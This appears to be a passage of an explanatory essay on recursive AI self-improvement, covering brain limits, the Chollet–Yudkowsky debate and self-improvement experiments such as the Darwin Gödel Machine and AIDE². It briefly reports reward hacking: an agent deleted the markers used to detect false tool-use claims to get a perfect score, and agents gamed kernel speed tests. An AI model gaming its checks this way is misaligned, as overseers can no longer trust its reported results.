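These figures come from very few brains: one elephant, half of one whale and four men. In *Eighty-six billion and counting*, Goriely (2024) reanalysed the data on the four men and a later study of five women, and concluded that the human average could be anywhere from 61 to 99 billion neurons. An older counting method gave 12.8 billion neurons for the minke whale's cortex, four times the new figure. According to *The uniqueness of the human brain*, the number of cortical neurons varies by 100 percent or more between people, so it is probably a poor guide to any individual's ability.

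Neurons use a lot of energy. *The Natural Science Underlying Big History* estimates that a human brain runs on about 20 watts, or 400 kilocalories a day. That is about a fifth of an adult's energy use, though the brain is only 2 percent of the body's mass. *From fossils to mind* notes that at one stage of childhood the brain takes more than 60 percent of the energy the body uses at rest. Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, found that energy use per neuron differed by only 40 percent across six species of rodents and primates, so a brain's energy use rises roughly in line with its number of neurons. A person with twice as many neurons would need about 400 more kilocalories a day. Most people today could eat that much more, but a forager in a bad season might have starved.

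A large head also has to fit through the mother's pelvis. The anthropologist Sherwood Washburn argued in 1960 that walking upright kept the human pelvis compact while brains grew, so women came to give birth earlier in the baby's development. A newborn's brain is 28 percent of adult size in humans and 43 percent in other primates, according to *Obstetrical Constraints and the Origin of Extended Postnatal Brain Maturation* (Frémondière, Haeusler and colleagues, 2024). Some researchers still defend Washburn's idea, known as the "obstetrical dilemma", as in *There is an obstetrical dilemma*, but the problem no longer looks unique to humans. *Comparative primate analysis shows that humans are not unique* (Torres-Tamayo, Schlager and colleagues, June 2026) reports that humans have the tightest fit of any ape, but that several smaller primates have a tighter one. In squirrel monkeys, the newborn's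 head is larger than the bony opening of the mother's pelvis. Birth therefore makes large heads risky but does not set a strict maximum for brain size, especially as most human brain growth comes afterwards.

The limit on speed is harder to get around. A neuron can fire only about a hundred times a second, so anything a person does in one second, such as recognising a face, can involve at most about a hundred sequential steps. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, compares this with an ordinary computer processor of the time, which could carry out about 10¹⁴ sequential steps in a day, or over a billion a second. That is about ten million times the rate of a neuron. A computer's advantage in thinking speed would be much smaller than this, because a brain has billions of neurons working at once and a single processor step does very little. But engineers can build faster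 processors, and nobody knows how to make neurons fire a thousand times faster.

### Training, schooling and the Flynn effect

Working memory is the small store that holds whatever a person is thinking about, such as the digit to carry in mental arithmetic. People with more working memory tend to do better on tests of fluid intelligence, so psychologists hoped that training working memory would raise fluid intelligence. In 2008 Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues reported that it did. Their participants practised a game called dual n-back. The player watches a series of squares while hearing a series of letters, and responds whenever either matches the one from n steps earlier. The game raises n as the player improves. After up to 19 days of training, the participants had improved more on a reasoning test than people who had not trained, and those who trained longer improved more.

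But the comparison group had done nothing between the tests, so some of the difference could have come from the trained group's effort or expectations. In 2013 Thomas Redick and colleagues ran a stricter experiment in which a comparison group practised visual search, also for 20 sessions. The n-back group became much better at n-back but no better at reasoning.

Most of the later evidence supports Redick. In 2016 Monica Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Charles Hulme combined 145 comparisons from 87 publications. Training improved performance on other memory tasks, but it produced no convincing gain in reasoning, reading comprehension or arithmetic when the comparison group had also done some activity. In 2015, Jacky Au and colleagues had analysed 20 n-back studies, but they estimated a gain equivalent to three or four IQ points. Even if they are right, nobody has shown that the gain makes further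 training more effective, as recursive self-improvement would require.

Ordinary schooling has a stronger record of raising IQ scores. In 2018, Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob pooled studies of more than 600,000 people, including some that compared people before and after a change in the school-leaving age. Each extra year of education raised scores by one to five points. The studies don't show whether school increases capacity or teaches a broad set of skills that help on the tests.

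The same uncertainty affects the Flynn effect, the rise in average IQ scores over the twentieth century. The political scientist James Flynn documented it in the 1980s in many countries, including the Netherlands, where the average score of young men called up for military service rose by about 20 points between 1952 and 1982. In 2015 Jakob Pietschnig and Martin Voracek combined results from almost four million people in 31 countries and found a rise of about 0.28 points a year between 1909 and 2013. Scores for fluid reasoning rose about twice as fast as scores for acquired knowledge, such as vocabulary.

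If these gains were all real gains in intelligence, the average person of 1909 would score about 70 by the standards of 2013, low enough to suggest an intellectual disability. Flynn thought this was absurd. He argued that schooling and modern work had taught people to sort things into abstract categories. Someone in 1900 who was asked what dogs and rabbits have in common might have said that you use dogs to hunt rabbits, while the expected answer on the test is that both are mammals. Other researchers attribute more of the gains to better nutrition and health, which could have improved brains themselves.

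In 2004 Jelte Wicherts and colleagues examined five sets of test results and found that the gains in IQ scores did not fit the pattern expected from a simple rise in the underlying abilities. Some of the increase therefore probably reflects how people take tests. In 2018 Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg showed that scores in Norway fell among men born after the mid-1970s, even between brothers, which suggests that the cause was a change in surroundings rather than in which families had more children. The Flynn effect is good evidence that surroundings can greatly change what people can do with brains of much the same genetic design, but it doesn't measure how much their capacity grew.

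### How minds have grown

Young animals' minds do expand, contrary to the claim that animals cannot expand their minds. A human brain more than triples in size after birth, and a twelve-year-old can solve problems that she couldn't have understood at four. But she doesn't direct this growth, and it stops when she grows up.

Capacity also changes over generations. According to *From fossils to mind*, the average volume inside the skull rose from about 600 cubic centimetres in *Homo habilis* to 1,350 in people today, although two later human species had brains less than half the size of ours. Breeding can change brains much faster. In 2013 Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues bred guppies, a small freshwater fish, for large or small brains. Within two generations the two groups' brains differed in size by about 9 percent, and the large-brained females did better on a test of number learning.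 The large-brained fish also had smaller guts and fewer young. A later guppy study, *Artificial selection on brain size leads to matching changes*, found that the larger brains contained more neurons.

Culture has increased human ability much more than biology has in the past ten thousand years. In *The intelligence explosion revisited*, Jebari and Lundborg (2018) distinguish intelligence, an individual's cognitive capacity, from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems, including with technology. Someone who can hold only a few numbers in mind can still multiply two six-digit numbers on paper, because the paper stores the intermediate results. They also don't have to invent written numbers or the multiplication method, which took other people centuries to develop.

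The report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), written largely at Google DeepMind, matches the processes behind human ability with three ways AI could improve recursively.

| Kind of improvement | In people | In AI |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic | Evolution changes the genes that shape the brain | AI systems write better code and design better models and chips |
| Memetic, or cultural | People pass on knowledge, methods and tools | AI systems produce proofs, programs and notes that later systems use or train on |
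| Cooperative | Specialists depend on one another and get more done | Specialised agents save resources, which pay for more agents and further specialisation |

They use AlphaZero, the Google DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, as an example of cultural improvement. It trained on the games it played, while its design stayed the same. They see cooperation as a separate process, because Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had spent his days farming or hunting, even with every physics book at hand. They doubt that specialisation has helped groups of AI agents much so far, because most of the gain comes from many similar agents working at the same time.

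Humans evolve very slowly, so their recent gains in ability have come almost entirely from culture and cooperation. People have therefore long been improving their own abilities, including their ability to make further improvements. Until recently, though, they had no quick way to redesign the system that does the thinking, which AI developers do routinely.

### What software can do that brains cannot

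It takes about thirty years to raise and train a surgeon, and her children inherit none of that training. A developer can copy a trained model in minutes, together with any notes it has stored, and run as many copies as the available chips allow. The developer can also pause a copy, restore an earlier version or move it to a faster computer. If many copies are learning at once, the developer can average the changes to their weights, so that each copy benefits from what all of them have learned. People have to share what they learn through speech and writing, which carry much less information.

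More chips let an AI model run faster, work on a problem for longer or run in more copies, but they don't add weights to its network. For a larger network, the developer normally has to train a new model. More copies don't necessarily make a better mind, either. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against thousands of people who discussed their moves online with the help of four strong players. Yudkowsky uses this game to argue that extra minds usually add less than larger, faster or better-designed ones. The game is weaker evidence about copies of an AI, because they can exchange information far faster than people in an online forum.

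Software is easier to change than a brain, even though nobody can yet read most of what a model's weights encode. A developer can save all of the weights, try a change, test the result and restore the old weights exactly if the change did harm, which a surgeon cannot do with a brain.

Brains have advantages too. They use very little power, and the computer scientist Neil Lawrence argues that people had to develop deep, compact ideas about the world and one another because they communicate slowly. Machines that can exchange data in bulk might never need to develop such ideas. Genewein and colleagues reply that models seem to pick up many of them from human writing, but are unsure whether this is enough.

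### Chollet's case against an explosion

François Chollet, who created the popular neural-network library Keras, thinks that people's dependence on culture counts against an intelligence explosion. In *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), he argued that intelligence always develops in a particular body, upbringing and society, so nobody can increase it indefinitely by improving the brain alone. Children who grow up without human contact don't acquire normal language, and people with exceptionally high IQs don't take over the world. His other main argument was that civilisation already improves itself by using its tools to make better tools, and this has not caused an explosion. He estimated that physics advanced about as much from 1950 to 2000 as from 1900 to 1950. He expected AI to join this process without changing its pace much.

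Yudkowsky answered Chollet passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He pointed out that even Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger or ten thousand times faster than other people's. The differences between people are small compared with the difference between people and chimpanzees, so we can't judge from them how far intelligence could go. By Chollet's reasoning, someone who had studied only the cleverest chimpanzees would conclude that no animal could reach the Moon.

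Chollet had also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no problem-solving method beats random guessing when averaged over all possible problems. He took this to mean that there is no such thing as general intelligence. Yudkowsky replied with the example of a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, a rule devised by Laplace puts the chance of heads on the next toss at

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

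so after 150 heads and 75 tails it gives about two-thirds. A rule that always answers 73 percent does slightly better if that happens to be the coin's true bias, and worse with most other coins. Laplace's rule is useless only where the past is no guide to the future, and the world isn't like that. One mind can therefore be more general than another in the world we live in, whatever is true of all possible worlds.

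His main evidence that AI can do without human culture was AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that surpassed the best human play after three days of practice against itself. But Go has exact rules and a clear winner, so the program could practise without limit entirely on a computer, whereas an AI that studies diseases has to wait for experiments.

Chollet predicted that an AI with a superhuman brain would probably achieve no more in the modern world than a clever person. The mathematical proofs of 2026 are strong evidence against this prediction, but they are compatible with his broader point about culture, since the models that produced them had trained on a large part of what people have written.

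The two men disagree less about the history of science than they seem to. Yudkowsky called it odd to describe the past ten thousand years as linear progress, given that the world economy has grown exponentially. But he broadly agreed that science has not sped up much in recent decades, which he blamed on badly run institutions. Exponential growth of a few percent a year is also far slower than an intelligence explosion. His better point was that feedback loops differ enormously in speed, from a savings account to a nuclear bomb.

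### Yudkowsky's argument from human evolution

Yudkowsky's own argument, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, begins with natural selection, which has no foresight and works through random changes to genes. Over a few million years, it turned our ape ancestors into humans who could do science. The fossil record shows no sign that each improvement took, say, ten times as long as the one before, so better minds apparently did not become steeply harder to produce. Selection pressure stayed fairly steady, whereas an AI that designed its own improvements would get better at designing them as it improved. He therefore expected such an AI either to stall early, because it was not yet good enough at improving itself, or to accelerate.

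He found further support in how much energy the brain uses. Suppose a mutation lets a brain do the same thinking with 19 percent of the body's energy instead of 20. If extra thinking brought little benefit, selection would favour a smaller brain that needed less food. Instead, the brains of human ancestors grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so extra thinking must have been worth the energy it used.

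However, language may account for much of the gap between people and chimpanzees, and a species can acquire language only once. Billions of people who share knowledge over centuries can reach the Moon even if each brain is only modestly better than an ape's. Yudkowsky raised this objection himself and answered that people may have gained only a small part of what communication can offer, since they still can't copy a whole skill from one head to another. He added that it would be surprising if no such leaps remained.

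It is also unclear what made human brains better. Yudkowsky thought it was mostly better "algorithms", because evolution can enlarge an organ quickly and would have produced people much sooner if size were enough. But *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* finds that the human brain has the proportions expected of a primate and is remarkable mainly for its number of neurons. *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* gives estimates of 86 billion neurons for people and 28 billion for chimpanzees. Apes may have been unable to eat enough to support more neurons until human ancestors overcame that limit, and a popular explanation is that they did so by cooking. If so, human evolution was more like running an existing design on more hardware than inventing a better one. Neuron counts can't settle this, because they show little about how the neurons are connected.

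Both analogies support weaker conclusions than their proponents wanted. Human evolution makes it unlikely that intelligence has a natural ceiling at the human level, because food, birth and slow neurons limited brains but don't limit computers. It is weak evidence about how fast a laboratory could make progress, since evolution was not limited by the price of chips or the length of training runs. Chollet's history shows that a feedback loop can run for centuries without explosive growth. But every loop in that history included people, who take decades to educate and can't be copied, so it is a good guide to AI research only while people determine how fast that research moves.

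Other comparisons give different answers. The economist Robin Hanson looked at past jumps in the rate of growth, such as those that came with farming and industry, and estimated that after the next one the economy would double every one to four weeks. Yudkowsky objected that everyone who forecasts this way picks a different set of past events and gets a different result, but the same objection applies to his own choice of human evolution. Good's argument depends on whether AI gets better at AI research faster than the research gets harder, which cannot be measured from fossils or the history of physics.

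## What self-improvement has been demonstrated, and where does it stop?

AI systems have improved themselves in several ways, sometimes substantially, but the gains have usually shrunk after a few rounds. Most of these systems got better at a task, such as chess or programming. Few experiments have tested whether a system also got better at finding improvements, which is what Good's argument requires.

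A rising score doesn't prove that a system has become better at improving itself, because an unchanged procedure can keep producing better programs for a while. A better test is to give the old and new improvers the same system to improve and the same budget. The definition in *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) requires the new version to make a comparable improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) also recommends a control that keeps the original improver while the rest of the system changes. Only a gain over that control shows that changing the improver helped.

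### Self-play and self-training

AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, with the rules of the game determining who won. Its neural network suggests promising moves, and a search then looks further ahead and usually finds a better move than the network's first choice. Training adjusts the network's weights so that it suggests what the search found, which gives the next search better suggestions to start from. In chess, AlphaZero began with random play and overtook Stockfish, then one of the strongest programs, after about four hours of training on thousands of chips. Its rating then levelled off. Training had made AlphaZero far better at chess but had not changed the training procedure, which its engineers had written.

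Most questions in ordinary language have no such rules, so researchers started with questions whose answers they already knew. In 2022 Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced STaR, the Self-Taught Reasoner. The model writes out its reasoning for each question, and the program keeps only the reasoning that led to the right answer. If the model fails, the program gives it the answer and prompts it for reasoning that leads there. The model then trains on the collected reasoning, and the process repeats. On a test of common sense, the score of a model with six billion weights rose from 37 to 72.5 percent, about the same as that of a model thirty times its size. The researchers ran the loop until the score stopped rising. The program checked only the final answer, so bad reasoning that reached the right answer by luck also went into the training data.

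Salvaggio credits much of the recent progress in mathematics and coding to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which is post-training on automatically checked answers. It applies STaR's idea on a much larger scale and also makes unsuccessful reasoning less likely. In January 2025 the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek reported that this method had raised its R1-Zero model's score on a US mathematics competition for school students from 15.6 to 71 percent, with no human examples of how to reason.

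Researchers disagree about how much of this is new ability. In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues compared models before and after such training. The trained models were better on the first attempt, but the original models solved more problems when given hundreds of attempts at each. This suggests that training mostly taught the models to do reliably what they could already do occasionally. Researchers at Nvidia then trained a model for much longer, and it solved some problems that the original model could not solve in any number of attempts. The limit Yue and colleagues found may therefore depend on the length and content of the training.

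A model can also run out of suitable problems to train on. "Absolute Zero" describes a method in which one model both sets the problems and solves them. The model writes small programming puzzles, a computer runs the code to find the answers, and the model gets the highest reward for setting puzzles it rarely solves. A model with seven billion weights gained about ten points on average across mathematics and programming tests, without any problems written by people. It modestly improved its ability to improve, by learning to set itself more useful exercises, but the rules for rewarding and training it stayed fixed.

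### The gap between generating and verifying

Language models can often recognise a good answer more reliably than they can produce one, much as a sudoku is easier to check than to solve. Researchers call this difference the generation-verification gap. A model with this gap can improve by generating many answers, picking out the better ones and training on those.

Suppose a model gets 30 percent of answers right, and a checker accepts 90 percent of the right answers but only 10 percent of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, 27 right ones and 7 wrong ones pass. The model now trains on examples that are 79 percent right. In general, checking multiplies the odds that an answer is right by

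a / b

where a is the chance that a right answer passes and b is the chance that a wrong one does. In the example a/b is 9, and the odds go from 3:7 to 27:7. If the checker accepts right and wrong answers equally often, a/b is 1, and the examples are no better than what the model was already producing. If the checker finds the wrong answers more convincing, training on its choices makes the model worse.

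When a model checks its own work, a/b tends to fall towards 1, because the early rounds remove the mistakes the model can spot and leave the ones that look right to it. Yuda Song and colleagues found in 2024 that this kind of self-training stopped helping within a few rounds. On questions of fact, they found no useful gap between a model's ability to check answers and its ability to produce them, since a model that doesn't know who wrote a novel usually can't check the answer either. Self-revision without outside feedback has the same weakness. In an experiment by Jie Huang and colleagues, GPT-4's score on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5 to 89 percent after it reviewed its answers twice.

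Taking a vote among the model's own answers delays the problem but doesn't solve it. A 2025 system called R-Zero writes its own questions and treats its most common answer to each as correct. As the questions got harder over three rounds, the share of these answers that were correct fell from 79 to 63 percent.

For *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, Schlak (2026) interviewed Zitong Yang, who wrote his Stanford doctoral dissertation on self-improving AI and was about to join OpenAI. Yang said that "the real gap on the way to autonomous systems is verification". He argued that the self-improvement loop may stop after one round if an AI can't tell whether its new version is any good.

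The fields in which self-improvement has worked fit this explanation. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MetaRSI / RSI2*, surveyed 45 recent systems and found that 69 percent relied on automatic checks such as software tests or answer keys. They also counted 55 self-improvement loops, 53 of them in fields where work can be checked by running a program or a simulation, or by reproducing a known result. Only one loop, a narrow system for classifying legal charges, was in law, economics, clinical medicine, history or philosophy. Models do about as well on exam questions in these five fields as in many fields that have several loops, but only experts can judge the real work in them.

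### Model collapse

Models trained on unchecked AI output can get worse with each generation, which researchers call model collapse. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained successive generations of a small language model, each on text from the previous one. They gave each model the start of a passage about medieval architecture, and the ninth generation continued it with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

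Rare information disappears first. Suppose a fact appears in one document out of every 1,000, and each new model trains on 1,000 documents written by the previous one. The chance that none of them contains the fact is 37 percent, and if none does, no later model can learn it from this data. Mistakes also build up, because each model copies the errors of the one before and adds its own. Jiang Zhang and colleagues note that this would happen even to a model that understood its own workings perfectly.

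One way to avoid collapse is to keep the original human data. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed in 2024 that errors grow steadily if each generation's output replaces the earlier data, but stay bounded if it is added to them. In their simplest mathematical model, generation n supplies only 1/n of the accumulated data and adds an error proportional to 1/n². The total error is therefore at most

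1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

times the error of the first model, however many generations follow. Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues reached a less reassuring result in the same year, that even a tiny share of AI-generated data can stop a larger training set from producing a better model. The two results are compatible, because an error can stay bounded without getting any smaller.

The other way is to check the output before training on it. STaR and R1-Zero trained mostly on their own output and improved because they used an answer key to select what to learn from. The key added information the models didn't have. Tan and colleagues argue that any real gain needs information from outside the loop, which could also come from a document, a scientific instrument or an expert. Without it, a loop can only make better use of the information the model already has.

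### Models that change their own weights

SEAL, which Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT published in 2025, lets the model decide what its training data should look like, a decision the researchers made in STaR. The model reads a passage and writes notes on it, such as a list of what the passage implies. A program trains the model on the notes and then tests it on questions about the passage, without showing it the passage again. The program rewards notes that lead to better answers, so the model learns to write more useful ones.

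After two rounds of this, a model with seven billion weights answered 47 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 33.5 percent when it trained on the passages alone. Training on its own notes worked slightly better than training on notes from the much larger GPT-4.1. SEAL got better at improving itself in the limited sense that it learned to write better training material. But it forgot earlier passages as it absorbed more. Each set of notes also took 30 to 45 seconds to evaluate, because this required training and testing a separate copy of the model.

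Later systems combine changes to the weights with changes to the scaffold. Tan and colleagues built MetaRSI, which chooses between creating new training data, editing the scaffold and training a small add-on to the weights. They tried it on an open model, Qwen3.5-35B. The model did all the diagnosing and proposing, and automatic tests scored the results. Editing only the scaffold raised the average score on four benchmarks by 6.6 points, and training only the weights raised it by 3.9. The full system raised it by 10.9 points on the same budget. Its score on SWE-bench Pro, a test of difficult software repairs, rose from 10.3 to 19.5 percent.

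### From proof to experiment

The theoretical ideal of a self-improving program is the Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. It can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that looks for rewrites. It makes a change only after proving that the change will bring more expected reward than continuing to search for a better one. This condition prevents it from making a change that brings a small gain now but rules out a larger one later.

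Nobody has built a useful Gödel machine, because almost no practical change comes with a proof that it will help. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a new testing tool for a programming agent, which sounds helpful but might confuse the agent, depending on its model and the task. AI has become very good at proving theorems, but that alone doesn't help much here, because a proof would have to start from exact premises about how a language model behaves when it gets a new tool, and nobody knows how to write those.

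The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces proof with experiment. It keeps an archive of programming agents, each consisting of Python code around the same frozen language model. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting files. In the main run, the agents practised on SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from open-source software. The cycle that produced agent number 24 went like this:

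1. **Choose a parent.** The program picks an agent from the archive at random, giving each one the weight

   1 / (1 + e^(−10(s − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + c)

   where s is its score and c is the number of its children that can still edit code. An agent that scores 40 percent and has no such children gets a weight of 0.27. One that scores 50 percent and has four gets 0.10. The program therefore favours good agents but also tries neglected ones.
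2. **Find a weakness.** OpenAI's model o1 reads the parent's code and the record of a task it failed, then proposes one general improvement. This parent could change a file only by writing out the whole file again, so the proposal was a more precise editing tool.
3. **Rewrite the code.** The parent carries out the proposal on its own code. It replaced the old command with one that swaps one piece of text for another, and that refuses to act if the text is missing or appears more than once. It also wrote tests for the new command.
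4. **Test the child.** The new agent attempts ten tasks and, if it can still edit code, fifty more. The most promising agents attempt 200 in total.
5. **Keep it or discard it.** Any child that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent. Number 24 became the ancestor of many later agents, which used its editing tool to rewrite themselves.

After 80 cycles, the best agent solved 50 percent of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20 percent at the start. The best comparable open-source agent built by people solved 51 percent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The archive was essential. When the researchers kept only the latest agent, the SWE-bench score reached 23 percent, because one bad rewrite harmed every later version.

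The researchers also ran a control in which the first agent did all the rewriting. The control reached 39 percent, so letting improved agents do the rewriting seems to have added 11 points. In the full version, 51 percent of new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5 percent in the control. Both results suggest the agents had become better at improving agents. However, the full run cost about $22,000 and the control about $10,000, so the extra spending may explain part of the difference.

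The improvements did not always work with other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best SWE-bench agent raised the score from 19 to 59.5 percent. But the best Polyglot agent gained only about one point with each of two other models.

In a side experiment, the researchers tried to stop agents from falsely claiming that they had used tools. They detected false claims with the help of special markers in the records. One agent removed the code that wrote the markers and got a perfect score without fixing the problem. A loop improves whatever its judge measures, so a flaw in the judge can stop real progress while the score keeps rising.

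Several successors change how the search works. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates an agent by how well all its descendants perform. Its inventors had found that an agent's own score can be a poor guide to how well its descendants will do. If so, an agent that is good at programming is not necessarily good at improving a programmer, although the Darwin Gödel Machine's design relies on the two abilities going together. In another successor, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, the judges evolve along with the agents, which makes it harder to tell whether a higher score means a better agent.

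### AI that improves the tools of AI

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, improves other programs, not its own code. Google's Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting points for further changes. AlphaEvolve sped up one kernel, a small program that runs a basic operation on a chip, by an average of 23 percent. That kernel multiplies the large tables of numbers used in training Gemini, and the speedup shortened Gemini's training by 1 percent. AlphaEvolve also sped up another kernel by up to 32.5 percent and found a better way to schedule jobs, which recovers 0.7 percent of Google's computing capacity worldwide.

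This is a real but weak feedback loop. Gemini helped to speed up the training of later Gemini models, which can then power AlphaEvolve, but the total saving was only 1 percent, or one day in a 100-day training run. A 23 percent speed-up cuts the time a kernel takes by about 19 percent, which implies that this kernel accounted for only about 5 percent of training time. Google DeepMind described the gains as moderate and said that each cycle took months.

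By 2026 a single researcher could run an automated experiment loop. In March the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released a simple one, in which an agent edits the training program for a small language model, runs it for five minutes, and keeps the edit if the model predicts text better. In about two days the agent found about 20 useful changes. Together they cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. The loop improved the training program without improving the agent itself.

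Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, added a second loop that does this. Their system, AIDE², has an inner agent that improves programs, many of them for machine learning, and an outer agent that rewrites the inner agent's code. Each new inner agent gets the same amount of money to spend on a set of practice tasks. It replaces the previous one only if its programs score better on data withheld from it.

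The system ran for eight days without human help. The outer agent tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, which raised the average score from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. The final agent also matched or beat the engineers' agent on four outside benchmarks, including one on weather forecasting, which was unlike any of the practice tasks. It had learned to pursue several approaches at once instead of always refining the best one so far, and to work from short summaries of its past attempts.

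The agent also cheated less, although nobody had selected for that. In a test on kernels, the share of cases where a program did well on the speed test but brought no such benefit in real use fell from 55 to 32 percent. Self-improvement therefore doesn't always make a system better at gaming its tests, at least when the test that selects the agents is hidden from them.

Progress slowed during the run, with five of the seven improvements coming in the first half. Two repeat runs found only two and four improvements. Chance was part of the difficulty, because a lucky score can let a worse agent take over and send the search in the wrong direction.

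### Did any of them get better at improving?

In the main AIDE² run, the engineers' agent did all the rewriting, so the run could show only that the inner agent got better at its research tasks. Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran what they call an ignition test, which compared an improved agent with the engineers' agent in charge of the outer loop. Each agent ran the loop three times, for 50 steps, from the same starting point. The final scores averaged 0.780 for the improved agent and 0.782 for the engineers' agent. The improved agent got close to its final score in about 20 steps instead of 40, but the results varied too much for three runs to establish a difference between the agents, and more runs would have cost too much.

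*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives clearer evidence. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the procedure for choosing what to improve next, and the agents couldn't change it. *Hyperagents* combines the part that does the task and the part that makes improvements into one program, which can edit both. The program practised on predicting which research papers a conference would accept and on designing rewards for training a simulated robot. In the process, it gave itself a memory for lessons from earlier attempts and a system for tracking which changes had helped.

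The researchers then moved the improved program to a new field, grading answers to Olympiad mathematics problems. They froze the part that makes improvements and gave it 50 attempts to produce a better grader. Starting from a score of 0, the original improver typically made no progress, while the practised one typically reached 0.63. Transferring only the improving part produced a gain of 0.62, compared with 0.10 for transferring only the part that does the task. So the system had become better at finding improvements, and the skill carried over to a different subject.

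The size of the gain is somewhat misleading, since the initial grader scored 0 only because its answers were in the wrong format. The advantage also mostly disappeared with time. After each version had made 200 attempts to improve itself, the practised one reached 0.64 and the original 0.61, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Practice gave the system a head start, but there is no clear evidence that it raised the level it could eventually reach.

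Tan and colleagues followed MetaRSI for longer, over five rounds of improvement. After the first round, they made two copies of the system. One kept its original improver, while the other could revise its improver between rounds. Both had the same budget for each round, but the second also had a separate budget for revising its improver.

| Average gain, in points | Original improver | Revised improver |
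|---|---|---|
| Round 1 (shared) | 10.9 | 10.9 |
| Round 2 | 4.9 | 7.2 |
| Rounds 3 and 4 together | 4.2 | 6.7 |
| Round 5 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Total | 20.7 | 26.2 |

The second round is the fairest comparison because both improvers started with the same system. In that round, the revised improver gained almost 50% more than the original, and in the fifth round it still gained twice as much. Being better at making improvements raised its total gain, but its gains still shrank in every round.

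The same happened when six leading models improved only their own scaffolds. On Terminal-Bench, the test of command-line work, they gained an average of 7.3 points in the first round, 2.8 in the second and 1.2 in the third. Each gain was about 40 percent of the one before, much like the shrinking series in Chalmers's counterexample to an explosion. If that pattern continued forever, the total gain would be only about 12 points.

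MetaRSI kept gaining for five rounds and the Darwin Gödel Machine for dozens of cycles, which contradicts part of the sceptical case. El Louadi (2025) wrote in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that every experiment designed to test self-improvement had levelled off after one or two cycles of modest gains. He was right that the gains shrink, but the Darwin Gödel Machine had already improved for much longer than that when he wrote.

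The tests cause some of the shrinking gains. By the third round, the six models averaged 91.3 percent on Terminal-Bench, so they could not have gained another 9 points even if they had become much better improvers. A measure without a maximum, such as the amount of computing needed to train a model to a given level, would be a fairer test of acceleration. The systems also had little room to improve because their underlying models stayed frozen or received only a small add-on. None of these experiments trained a much larger model for each new generation, as an AI company can.

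## Is AI already speeding up the building of AI?

AI is speeding up some of the work at the companies that build it. One of them, Anthropic, has probably been improving its models about twice as fast as before. AI may account for most of that speed-up, but Anthropic has withheld much of the best evidence. Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up of its own as recently as October 2026.

People who disagree about this are often measuring different things. An engineer with an AI agent may write more code without finishing projects sooner. A team may finish more projects without making more discoveries, and the discoveries it does make may not improve the next model much. Good's argument depends on how fast the models improve. That rate is harder to measure than code or working hours, and it also depends on factors such as how many chips a company buys.

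### Code

Anthropic reports that its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day to the company's shared codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The amount per engineer had stayed roughly constant from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and climbed faster in 2026, when models began to work alone for longer. Tom's Hardware reported that Claude now writes more than 80 percent of the code added.

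Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code regardless of their quality. Code can pass its tests and still be poor. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, examined AI agents' solutions that had passed the automatic tests in a version of SWE-bench. The software's maintainers would have rejected about half of them, according to a March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*. Anthropic's engineers review code before merging it, which should catch some of the bad code but also takes up their time.

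Writing code is also only part of an engineer's job. Suppose it takes 40 percent of her time, and AI makes it eight times faster. Coding then takes 5 percent of a week and her other work still takes 60 percent, so she finishes a week's work in 65 percent of a week, or only about 1.5 times as fast.

This calculation assumes that she keeps doing the same work, but more projects become worth trying when code takes less effort to write. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an Anthropic researcher who said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. Thomas Kwa of METR argued in July that, under standard economic assumptions, an eightfold rise in code implies that coding agents alone have made each researcher more than twice as productive.

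Anthropic has also published measures other than lines of code. In May 2026 Claude succeeded at 76 percent of the company's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, up from 26 percent six months earlier. In another internal test, each new model tries to make a training program run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. The time saved on a real training run can be far smaller if engineers have already tuned the code, as when AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent.

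### Hours

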